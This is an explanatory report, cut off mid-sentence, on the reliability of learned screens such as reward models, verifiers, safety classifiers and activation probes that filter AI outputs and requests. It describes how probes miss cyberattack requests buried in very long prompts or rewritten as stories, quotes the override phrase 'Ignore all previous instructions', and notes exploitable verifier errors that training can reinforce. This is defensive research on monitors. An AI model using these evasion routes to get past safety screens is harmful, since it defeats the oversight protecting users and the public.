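# Reliability of learned predictors that screen AI outputs at scale

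## What is a learned screen, and what do its error rates mean at scale?

A learned screen is a model trained on a limited set of labelled examples to score or filter candidates, including far more candidates than people could check. The candidates may be answers to a mathematics problem, computer programs, user requests to a chatbot, research proposals or whole AI systems. Screens exist because AI has made candidates easy to produce, while checking whether one is good can still take an experiment or hours of an expert's time. Anthropic, for instance, runs automated classifiers on every request that users send to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its large language models.

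People who deploy a screen estimate its error rates from labelled examples, usually hundreds or thousands of them. Over millions of candidates, even low error rates can produce many errors, and the rates measured on those examples may no longer hold.

### From generator to shortlist

A generator, which can be any model, person or procedure, produces the candidates. An experiment or expert judgement could establish each candidate's true quality, though many studies use a stronger model in place of the expert. The screen gives each candidate a score as a proxy for its true quality, and a rule turns the scores into decisions.

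A screen can pass every candidate on the right side of a fixed score, which is a threshold rule, or only the best-scoring one or few, which is a ranking rule. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call the threshold rule verification and distinguish it from ranking, though they concede that the boundary can be unclear in practice. The difference matters when every candidate in a batch is bad, because a threshold rule can reject them all while a ranking rule always passes at least one. Candidates that pass go to a proper check if resources allow, and otherwise straight into use.

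Some pipelines use several screens in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a first classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second, which is more accurate but needs more compute, for the final decision. Since the first classifier only escalates conversations and never refuses them, it can flag many harmless ones in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it reads everything.

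### Kinds of screen and where their labels come from

A reward model gives a response a single score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. People, an automatic test of correctness or another language model rank two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the rankings. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself, and a single threshold across different prompts is hard to justify. This is not a problem in best-of-N selection, a common use of reward models, because the developer generates N responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

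Verifiers judge whether an answer or a program is correct, and not all of them are learned. Stroebl and colleagues use unit tests, short programs that run the candidate code and compare its results with the expected ones. The test cases, written by people, serve as labels. Learned verifiers usually take their labels from reference answers. The two kinds can err in opposite directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Not all learned verifiers lean towards acceptance, though. In another study in the survey, a reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

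An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade candidates. Malik and colleagues used two of them to build the factual-accuracy part of their benchmark. Each judged independently whether a response was accurate, and the researchers kept a label only where both agreed. A judge needs no training examples of its own. It grades according to its general training and the wording of the prompt, and people use human labels only to check it, as Malik and colleagues did with spot checks. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes.

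Safety classifiers screen for harmful requests or outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that screens for dangerous biology. When it flags something, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. Anthropic develops the classifier's training data, including the labels, from a written "constitution" of rules on what to allow and what to block.

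An activation probe does a similar job with less computation by using the internal activations of the language model handling the request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. This adds very little computation because the language model has already produced the activations. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short prompts, and the longer exchanges were synthetic. The researchers also tried a cascade with two thresholds, in which a prompt with a low score passes, one with a high score triggers the safeguard, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between.

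The last kind, a forecaster of outcomes, predicts the result of a test that nobody has run yet. A laboratory with five thousand proposed experiments and the budget for twenty might train a forecaster on its past experiments and run the twenty with the best forecasts. The labels are recorded outcomes, which exist only for proposals that somebody thought worth trying.

### Two errors, and a term with two meanings

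A false accept is a bad candidate that passes the screen, and the false accept rate is the share of all bad candidates that pass. A false reject is a good candidate that the screen stops, and the false reject rate is the share of all good candidates that are stopped. People often misread these rates as the share of passed candidates that are bad and the share of stopped candidates that are good.

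The research literature uses "false positive" for both errors. Kramár and colleagues, like most people who work on safety classifiers, use it for a harmless prompt that the probe flags. Stroebl and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Both usages make sense, since a safety classifier detects harm and a verifier detects correctness, but a "1% false positive rate" refers to opposite errors in the two fields. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on how to allocate computation when verifiers are imperfect, avoids the problem by using "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

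Both rates depend on where people draw the line between good and bad. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction comes from a change in policy, and could have happened without the classifier getting better at telling good from bad.

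### Curves, areas and probabilities

Suppose a safety classifier gives four bad requests suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five good ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If it stops every request that scores above 0.75, it stops two bad requests and no good ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 stops three bad requests and one good one, and lowering it to 0.25 stops all four bad requests and two good ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bad items stopped (vertical axis) against the share of good items stopped (horizontal axis) at each threshold. Verifier papers such as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) instead plot the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, which flips the curve but leaves the area under it unchanged.

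This area, the AUC, equals the probability that a random member of the class the score should pick out scores higher than a random member of the other class, which is how *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it. In the example, the bad request has the higher score in seventeen of the twenty pairs of one bad and one good request, so the AUC is 0.85. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

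Precision is the share of stopped requests that are bad. At the threshold of 0.5, it is three out of four. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of bad requests in the whole pool, which here is four out of nine. If there were a hundred times as many good requests, with the same spread of scores, the same threshold would stop three bad requests and a hundred good ones. Precision would fall from 75% to 3%, but the ROC curve and the AUC would not change.

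A score is calibrated if one can read it as a probability: of a thousand requests with a score of 0.1, about a hundred should be bad. Calibration and AUC are separate properties. Halving all nine scores would ruin a classifier's good calibration but leave its AUC at 0.85. Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of good and bad examples, and a score of 0.99 meant a 99% chance of harm in that mixture. Where only 1 request in 10,000 is bad, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1%. Even perfect calibration describes only averages over many candidates, and *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* proves that any perfectly calibrated classifier will draw a suboptimal shortlist from some pools of candidates.

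### Ten million candidates

Suppose a screen checks 10 million candidates, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. It misses 5% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 0.5% of the good ones. Most people would call that a good screen.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

Fifty bad candidates pass the screen, which is acceptable if they are spam but may be far too many if they are working instructions for a weapon. About 1 in 199,000 of the items that pass is bad, a rate about twenty times lower than in the original pool. Of the 50,945 items the screen stops, only 950 are bad, which is a precision of 1.9%. A team that spent five minutes reviewing each stopped item would need about 4,200 hours and would find nothing wrong with about 98% of them.

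A better detection rate barely improves precision. Halving the miss rate from 5% to 2.5% leaves precision at 1.9%, whereas cutting the false reject rate tenfold, to 0.05%, raises it to 16%. For half the rejected candidates to be bad, the screen could wrongly reject no more than about 1 good candidate in 10,500.

Deployed systems do work in this range. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for its successor on live traffic. On 10 million conversations, these figures would mean 38,000 and 5,000 refusals. The first figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only about 19 conversations. Both figures include justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, though where harmful requests are rare,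 most refusals can easily be mistaken.

The arithmetic also explains the appeal of cascades. Suppose a first stage that takes little compute flags a tenth of the 10 million candidates for a second stage, including 99% of the bad ones. About 1 in 1,000 of the million flagged candidates is then bad, a base rate ten times as high. If the second stage has the error rates of the original screen, it wrongly stops about 5,000 good candidates instead of 50,000, and precision rises to about 16%. The cascade misses a few more bad candidates, because either stage can miss one. The 16% is also optimistic, because it assumes that the second stage is as accurate on the good candidates it receives as on any others, even though the first stage flagged them for looking suspicious.

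### What the AUC leaves out

A screen for rare events has to operate at the far left of the ROC curve, where it stops almost none of the good candidates. The AUC averages over the whole curve, most of which corresponds to thresholds nobody would use. Suppose screen A scores 90% of bad candidates above every good one, but does no better than chance at separating the remaining 10% from good ones. Screen B scores 5% of good candidates above every bad one, and the rest of the good candidates below every bad one. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the operator of the 10-million pool can tolerate wrongly stopping 1 good candidate in 10,000, screen A catches 900 of the 1,000 bad candidates and screen B catches none.

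Real screens can fail in the same way. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a test on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. A model judged each solution 16 times, and the researchers used 100 valid solutions to choose a threshold that would reject at most 5% of valid ones. Under simple voting, at least two of the 100 valid solutions received 16 rejecting votes out of 16. The threshold therefore had to be above 16, which no solution could reach, so the screen stopped none of the 58 invalid solutions in the test set. A second method, which took votes on specific alleged errors, stopped 45 of the 58 and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. The samples are small, but the difference between the methods is too large to be due to chance.

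The relevant part of a verifier's ROC curve is where it accepts almost no wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a generator can reach with an imperfect verifier, however many answers it samples, depends on this part of the curve. Measurements with few samples cannot predict it.

### Choosing the threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows from the harm each type of error does. Let p be the probability that a candidate is bad. Passing it has an expected harm of p times the harm of a false accept, and stopping it has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false reject. Stopping does less expected harm when p exceeds the harm of a false reject divided by the sum of the two harms. If a false accept does a thousand times as much harm as a false reject, the screen should stop every candidate with more than about a 0.1% chance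 of being bad. Such a screen can be well set even if only 2% of the candidates it stops are bad.

The same ratio, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false reject, also determines whether a screen is worth using. If a false reject counts as one unit of loss and the ratio is 1,000, the screen in the table results in a loss of 50,000 units from misses and 49,995 from false rejects. That total is about a tenth of the million units lost if every candidate passed. At a ratio of 10, the loss is about 50,500 units with the screen and 10,000 without it. The break-even ratio is about 53. A screen with a 95% detection rate can therefore do more harm than good, and its ROC curve doesn't show this.

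Stroebl and colleagues studied how penalties for faulty programs affect the best number of attempts for a language model to make. A correct program that passed the unit tests earned 1 point, and a faulty program that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the scenario. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer if faulty programs lost points, because each further attempt might produce a faulty program that passed the tests. For weak models and large penalties, the best number could be zero.

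Few operators can apply the formula directly, because few know precisely how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Kramár and colleagues weight the rate of false rejects on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, one missed attack would count as much as about a thousand wrongly flagged requests if 1 request in 10,000 were an attack. Others fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their second-stage classifier so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Give Up to Get More* fixes the share of wrong answers that may pass on a calibration set. Any such choice implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error, even if nobody has calculated it.

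Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In biology it went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. By August 2026 it had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. The announcement gives no false accept rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from each. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

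### How a measured error rate stops holding

These calculations all assume that the 5% and the 0.5% are correct. Both were measured on a particular set of candidates, and they can be wrong in different ways that require different remedies.

The candidates may change without anyone intending harm. Users may take up a new subject, or a new model may write in a different style from the one that produced the labelled examples. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without access to reference answers stopped 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. Labelling a random sample of current candidates would reveal a drop like that.

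Selection can make a screen fail even when neither the candidates nor the screen changes. Keeping only the highest-scoring candidates tends to favor those the screen overrates, and a random audit would miss this because the average error over all candidates stays the same. The risk depends on how many candidates are drawn. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers with one that never does, and proves that the loss in success rate is at most the number of candidates times the average false accept rate. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point with ten candidates. With a thousand, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss.

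KL divergence is a common measure of how much a selection rule changes the distribution of outputs. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. If a generator produces short and long answers equally often and selection shifts the mix to 90% short and 10% long, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Keeping a fraction q of the candidates gives a divergence of ln(1/q). This is only 0.005 nats for the safety screen in the table, which passes 99.5% of all outputs, and 4.6 nats for a shortlist of the top 1%.

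An adversary changes the candidates in response to what the screen accepts, so the pattern of the errors matters more than their rate. If a 5% false accept rate reflects pure chance, one bad attempt in twenty gets through and the attacker learns nothing from the success. But if the 5% consists of every bad request that contains a certain phrase, the false accept rate is 100% for anyone who finds the phrase. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable when a model in training can produce the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

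## How much accuracy is lost when candidates differ from the training data?

A predictor can lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of its accuracy, depending on what has changed. A mismatch between the training data and the candidates being screened is called "distribution shift". The kind of candidate, the base rate or what counts as good can change, and these changes need different remedies.

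People may use a classifier trained on short prompts to screen long ones, or a verifier built for mathematics to check chemistry. The standard for a good answer stays the same, but nobody can work out the new error rates without labelling some of the new candidates. Screens that involve no learning have this problem too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

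A change in the base rate is easier to handle. If bad candidates become rarer but look the same as before, the false accept and false reject rates don't change. Only precision and calibration get worse. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the calibration. For example, if the odds of a bad candidate are a hundred times lower in the new pool, the operator divides the odds that each score implies by a hundred.

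A change in what counts as a good output is the easiest kind of shift to overlook. For example, once Anthropic decided to let users look for software vulnerabilities, any classifier that followed the old rules would have been wrong to block those requests. Testing against the old labels can't reveal these errors, because the labels follow the old rules too. Somebody has to relabel the examples under the new rules to find them.

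The kind of candidate and the base rate often change together. A better generator, for example, makes different mistakes and fewer of them.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a developer collects attacks from a public list of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and harmless prompts from chat logs. "Ignore all previous instructions" appears in 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. A screen that detects only this phrase misses 5% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless prompts, and a test on fresh prompts from the same two sources will show the same error rates. If 20% of next month's attacks contain the phrase, the screen will miss the other 80%.

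In shortcut learning, the screen learns a feature that correlates with the label only in its training data. Training rewards any feature that predicts the labels, and nothing in the data distinguishes a shortcut from the property the developer cares about.

Probes for malicious prompts appear to rely on shortcuts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues, whose probes scored above 98% on prompts like those in their training data but failed to generalise because they had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction. It also cites a study by Fomin in which the AUC of malicious-prompt classifiers was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets not used in training. The dataset-specific shortcuts that Fomin identified inside the models did not account for that gap, so a screen can contain shortcuts and still lose accuracy for some other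 reason.

One defence is to add training examples that break misleading associations. A probe for cyberattacks could learn to flag any mention of hacking, so its developers can include harmless questions about hacking among the examples it should pass. Google DeepMind did this for the Gemini probes.

### Probes for cyber misuse at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary user traffic, attacks, and harmless questions about security, which they call "hard negatives". Both the attacks and the hard negatives included short examples and conversations with several turns. One hard negative asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

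The researchers set each probe's threshold using a validation set that contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks. The test data included new examples of everything in the training data, plus four categories absent from both the training and validation data: ordinary requests inside very long prompts, attacks inside very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The ordinary traffic in the validation set also came from a different Google product than the training traffic and excluded coding, while the ordinary traffic in the test set consisted entirely of coding requests.

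The researchers built the long prompts synthetically by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, they put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers set each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates on the validation set, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for wrongly stopped hard negatives and 50 for wrongly stopped ordinary traffic. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to flag ordinary requests, while an occasional mistake on a security question seemed acceptable. The validation set had no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 could not influence the thresholds. It affected only the overall error on the test data, which they calculated with the same weights.

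The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The mean linear probe takes a simple average. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. A highest-token probe (the researchers call it MultiMax) has several detectors, takes the highest score that any token reaches on each, and adds these up. A sliding-window probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The researchers also tested probes that AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, had designed, and three Gemini models with a prompt asking them to classify the request. These are the main results, in per cent:

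| Screen | Short ordinary traffic stopped | Long ordinary traffic stopped | Multi-turn hard negatives stopped | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.67 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.11 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 4.92 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
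| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.72 | 6.56 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 2.53 |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 11.48 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.28 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 14.75 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 3.71 |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05 | 0.5 | 8.20 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |
| Highest-token probe, trained as an attention probe | 1.88 | 43.97 | 70.49 | 8.35 | 0.0 | 2.70 | 21.93 |
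| Highest-token probe, 20 detectors | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.84 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 38.14 |

The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. The mean linear probe's miss rate rose from 13.69% to 99.13%, so an attacker could evade it almost every time by pasting in enough code. Results on short prompts alone would not have revealed the attention probe's weakness, since it did about as well on them as the probes that coped with length.

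The attention probe missed about 65 times as large a share of the long attacks as the version trained on long prompts, but its weighted error was not much higher (3.53% versus 2.38%). A single summary figure depends on how many of the test sets contain the shift and how much weight they get.

Large language models can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, while the larger Flash and Pro models did no worse on long attacks than on short ones.

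Besides length, the type of attack affected accuracy. The sliding-window probe, which the researchers selected for further work, missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks even though its training data included synthetic ones. It missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Some of the test sets were small. The rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of only 61 conversations, so small differences in those rates mean little.

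### Why length broke the probes

A probe that averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt can miss an attack when the prompt is long. Suppose each attack token scores +3, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe blocks any prompt with an average above 0. A 1,000-token prompt that is half attack and half code averages +1, so the probe blocks it. If the same 500 attack tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.998, almost the same as for harmless code, and the probe lets the prompt through.

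An attention probe can resist dilution only by giving the attack tokens far more weight. The weight of a token is proportional to the exponential of a learned relevance score. For 500 attack tokens to receive half of the total weight in the short prompt, their relevance scores need be no higher than those of the other tokens. In the long prompt they must be higher by about 7.5, the natural logarithm of 1,799. A probe trained only on short prompts has had no reason to learn such a large difference. (Kramár and colleagues write in one place that the attention probe flags too many long prompts, but in their results it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.)

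Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt triggers the probe 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. This would explain why the two highest-token probes in the table caught every long attack but stopped 44% and 82% of the harmless long traffic. A third probe, which used sliding windows in training and the highest token score when deployed, also caught every long attack and stopped a more tolerable 6.53% of the harmless long traffic.

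Distribution shift can damage a screen's threshold, its ranking or both. Suppose a screen blocks prompts that score above 4, and three short harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3 while three short attacks score 5, 6 and 7. If lengthening the prompts adds 4 to every score, the harmless prompts score 5, 6 and 7 and the attacks score 9, 10 and 11. The screen now blocks all six, but it still ranks every attack above every harmless prompt, so raising the threshold to 8 would make it perfect again. If lengthening the prompts instead moves all six scores close to 5 in no particular order, the ranking is lost and no threshold will separate the attacks from the harmless prompts.

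An error rate at one threshold can't show which of these has happened. For the highest-token probes, a separate threshold for long prompts might have removed many of the false rejects, and an operator could easily apply one because prompt length is known. But choosing that threshold would require labelled long prompts, and the validation set had none. The lack of long prompts also affected the choice of probe. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but often another version would have done much better on the test data.

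Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but the probe then stopped 1.17% of harmless long traffic instead of none. It also cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and the training program has to keep moving them in and out. The sliding-window and AlphaEvolve probes came close to the same result after training only on short prompts. A better design can therefore substitute for data from the new distribution, at least when the designers know what will change, as Kramár and colleagues did with prompt length.

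### Stronger generators, same screen

Developers can cause a shift themselves by replacing the generator with a better one, which gives different wrong answers to the same questions.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifier saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. For each problem, it judged eight solutions from each generator, half of them wrong where possible.

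The verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger, while their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly. The fall in the rejection rate from 68% to 17% that Gupta and Joshi report comes from this study. The study compared different generators, so it doesn't show what happens while a single generator is being trained. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar decline in checkers that have reference answers as only a hypothesis.

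Strong generators' wrong answers are probably more convincing in themselves, rather than harder to catch because they occur on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers rejected wrong answers to it. Difficulty did affect how often correct answers were rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

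A verifier that rejects 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's can be nearly useless for the strong generator, even though the answers it accepts are more accurate. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers, and the weak generator is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%. Screening then reduces the share of wrong answers from 70% to about 45% for the weak generator, but only from 30% to about 28% for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect. When GPT-4o screened answers from two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger models shrank by 75.7%. With strong generators, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than a model with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much.

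Two papers on unit tests seem to contradict each other about how the false positive rate changes with the strength of the model that wrote the programs. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate, whereas *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the rate rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both use programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and an extended set of tests to establish which programs are correct. The second paper takes its samples from the data that Stroebl and colleagues released.

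Stroebl and colleagues report the chance that a program that passed is wrong, whereas *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports the chance that a wrong program passes. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of the problems, the strong one solves 90%, and every correct program passes. If each model writes 1,000 programs, 900 of the weak model's are wrong and about 14 of those pass, which is 12% of its 114 passing programs. Only 100 of the strong model's are wrong and 31 of those pass, which is about 3% of its 931 passing programs. A wrong program is therefore about twenty times as likely to pass if it comes from the strong model, but a program that passes is also more likely to be correct if it comes from the strong model.

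*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* misleadingly describes its finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but both findings can be true. Someone about to run a program that passed the tests needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Judging whether the tests still work as a screen requires the probability that a wrong program passes, which is also what Zhou and colleagues measured.

Stroebl and colleagues describe a mundane error in a solution to a problem that asks for a function returning only the positive numbers in a list. The faulty solution also converts every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Stroebl and colleagues found that the difference between weak and strong models came largely from problems whose tests were similarly poor.

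### Reward models on a new generator's answers

Unlike a unit test, which gives a pass or a fail, a reward model gives a score, so it needs a pass threshold that may have to change with the generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares the scores that 19 reward models gave to MATH-500 answers from two generators, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's for 16 of the 19 reward models. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

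So the larger model's answers, right and wrong, had received higher scores. The old threshold no longer worked even though the ranking still held, as in the example where length added 4 to every score. Resetting the threshold requires only some labelled correct answers from the new generator, which is far less work than training a new reward model. However, the evidence is limited to mathematics and two models from the same family, and a count of 9 out of 19 does not measure the size of any remaining difference.

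Other results for reward models are less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, became less accurate as training changed the generator and the reward model stayed fixed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports on Weaver, a system that combines the scores of several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with roughly 81% for LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's accuracy was about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge. The order of the two methods reversed, which can't be explained by GPQA being harder for both.

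### When transfer succeeds

A screen stays accurate on unfamiliar data if the features that separated good from bad in training still separate them, and if its score still responds to those features in the same way. An attack inside a million tokens of code still contains the same incriminating words, so a probe that examines ten tokens at a time can find it. Malicious prompts from different sources may have fewer features in common.

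David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested probes on three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) using 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat. They tested each probe on a dataset that they had left out of its training. In Gemma's activations, the direction that distinguished malicious from harmless prompts varied between datasets, and the probes' average AUC was only 0.74. In Llama and Qwen, the datasets shared a direction, and the average AUC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen.

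The researchers then added a short instruction to the end of each prompt, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. Gemma's figure rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The gain was smaller in the main test, which compared the malicious prompts of each left-out dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. For Llama, AUC on two of the harder datasets rose from about 80 to about 90.

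The meaning of the classes hardly mattered. An instruction to classify the input as an unexplained "A" or "B" worked about as well as one with meaningful classes, while an irrelevant fact about the ocean did not improve Llama's probe. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify makes it represent different sources more uniformly, and they don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness as such. An instruction to read the message carefully and answer completely helped Llama's probe on some datasets but cut its AUC on another from 83 to 63, so an average gain can hide a loss on a particular dataset.

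At a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless prompts, many attacks still get through. David and Fomin say their detection rates at this threshold are in the same range as that of another study's probe, which caught 43% of the bad inputs.

The clearest success comes from an artificial task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight names, each paired with an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the names. They used a probe to predict the correct action from the model's activations, and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning that the answer was wrong. They then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. Under each of these changes, in all six models tested, the probe's warnings still identified wrong answers better than the model's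 own confidence did, by an average of 0.10 AUC.

Unlike in the other cases, the changes here affected only the surface of the task. The correct answer was always the action paired with the name in the question. Ravulapalli and colleagues had checked that the probe depended on that pairing by keeping the list the same and changing only which name the question asked about. Averaged over 16 models, the probes were right about half the time in this check, whereas a probe that had learned a shortcut, such as picking the last action on the list, would have been right one time in eight. Developers of safety classifiers can seldom run such a clean check, because changing a prompt from harmful to harmless usually changes much of its wording as well.

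With two changes at once, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in five of the six models and lost it in the one where it had been weakest. This comparison is also a lenient standard, because the probe can become less accurate and still keep its lead if the model's confidence becomes less accurate by the same amount.

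## Why do the highest-scoring candidates disappoint?

Picking the highest scorers favours candidates that the screen overrates, because every score contains some error and a candidate is more likely to come top if the error raises its score.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is unbiased, with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

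The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, this happens 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper reported much lower disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

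### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, that the two are independent and normally distributed, and that the error averages zero. The expected quality of a candidate with a given score is then

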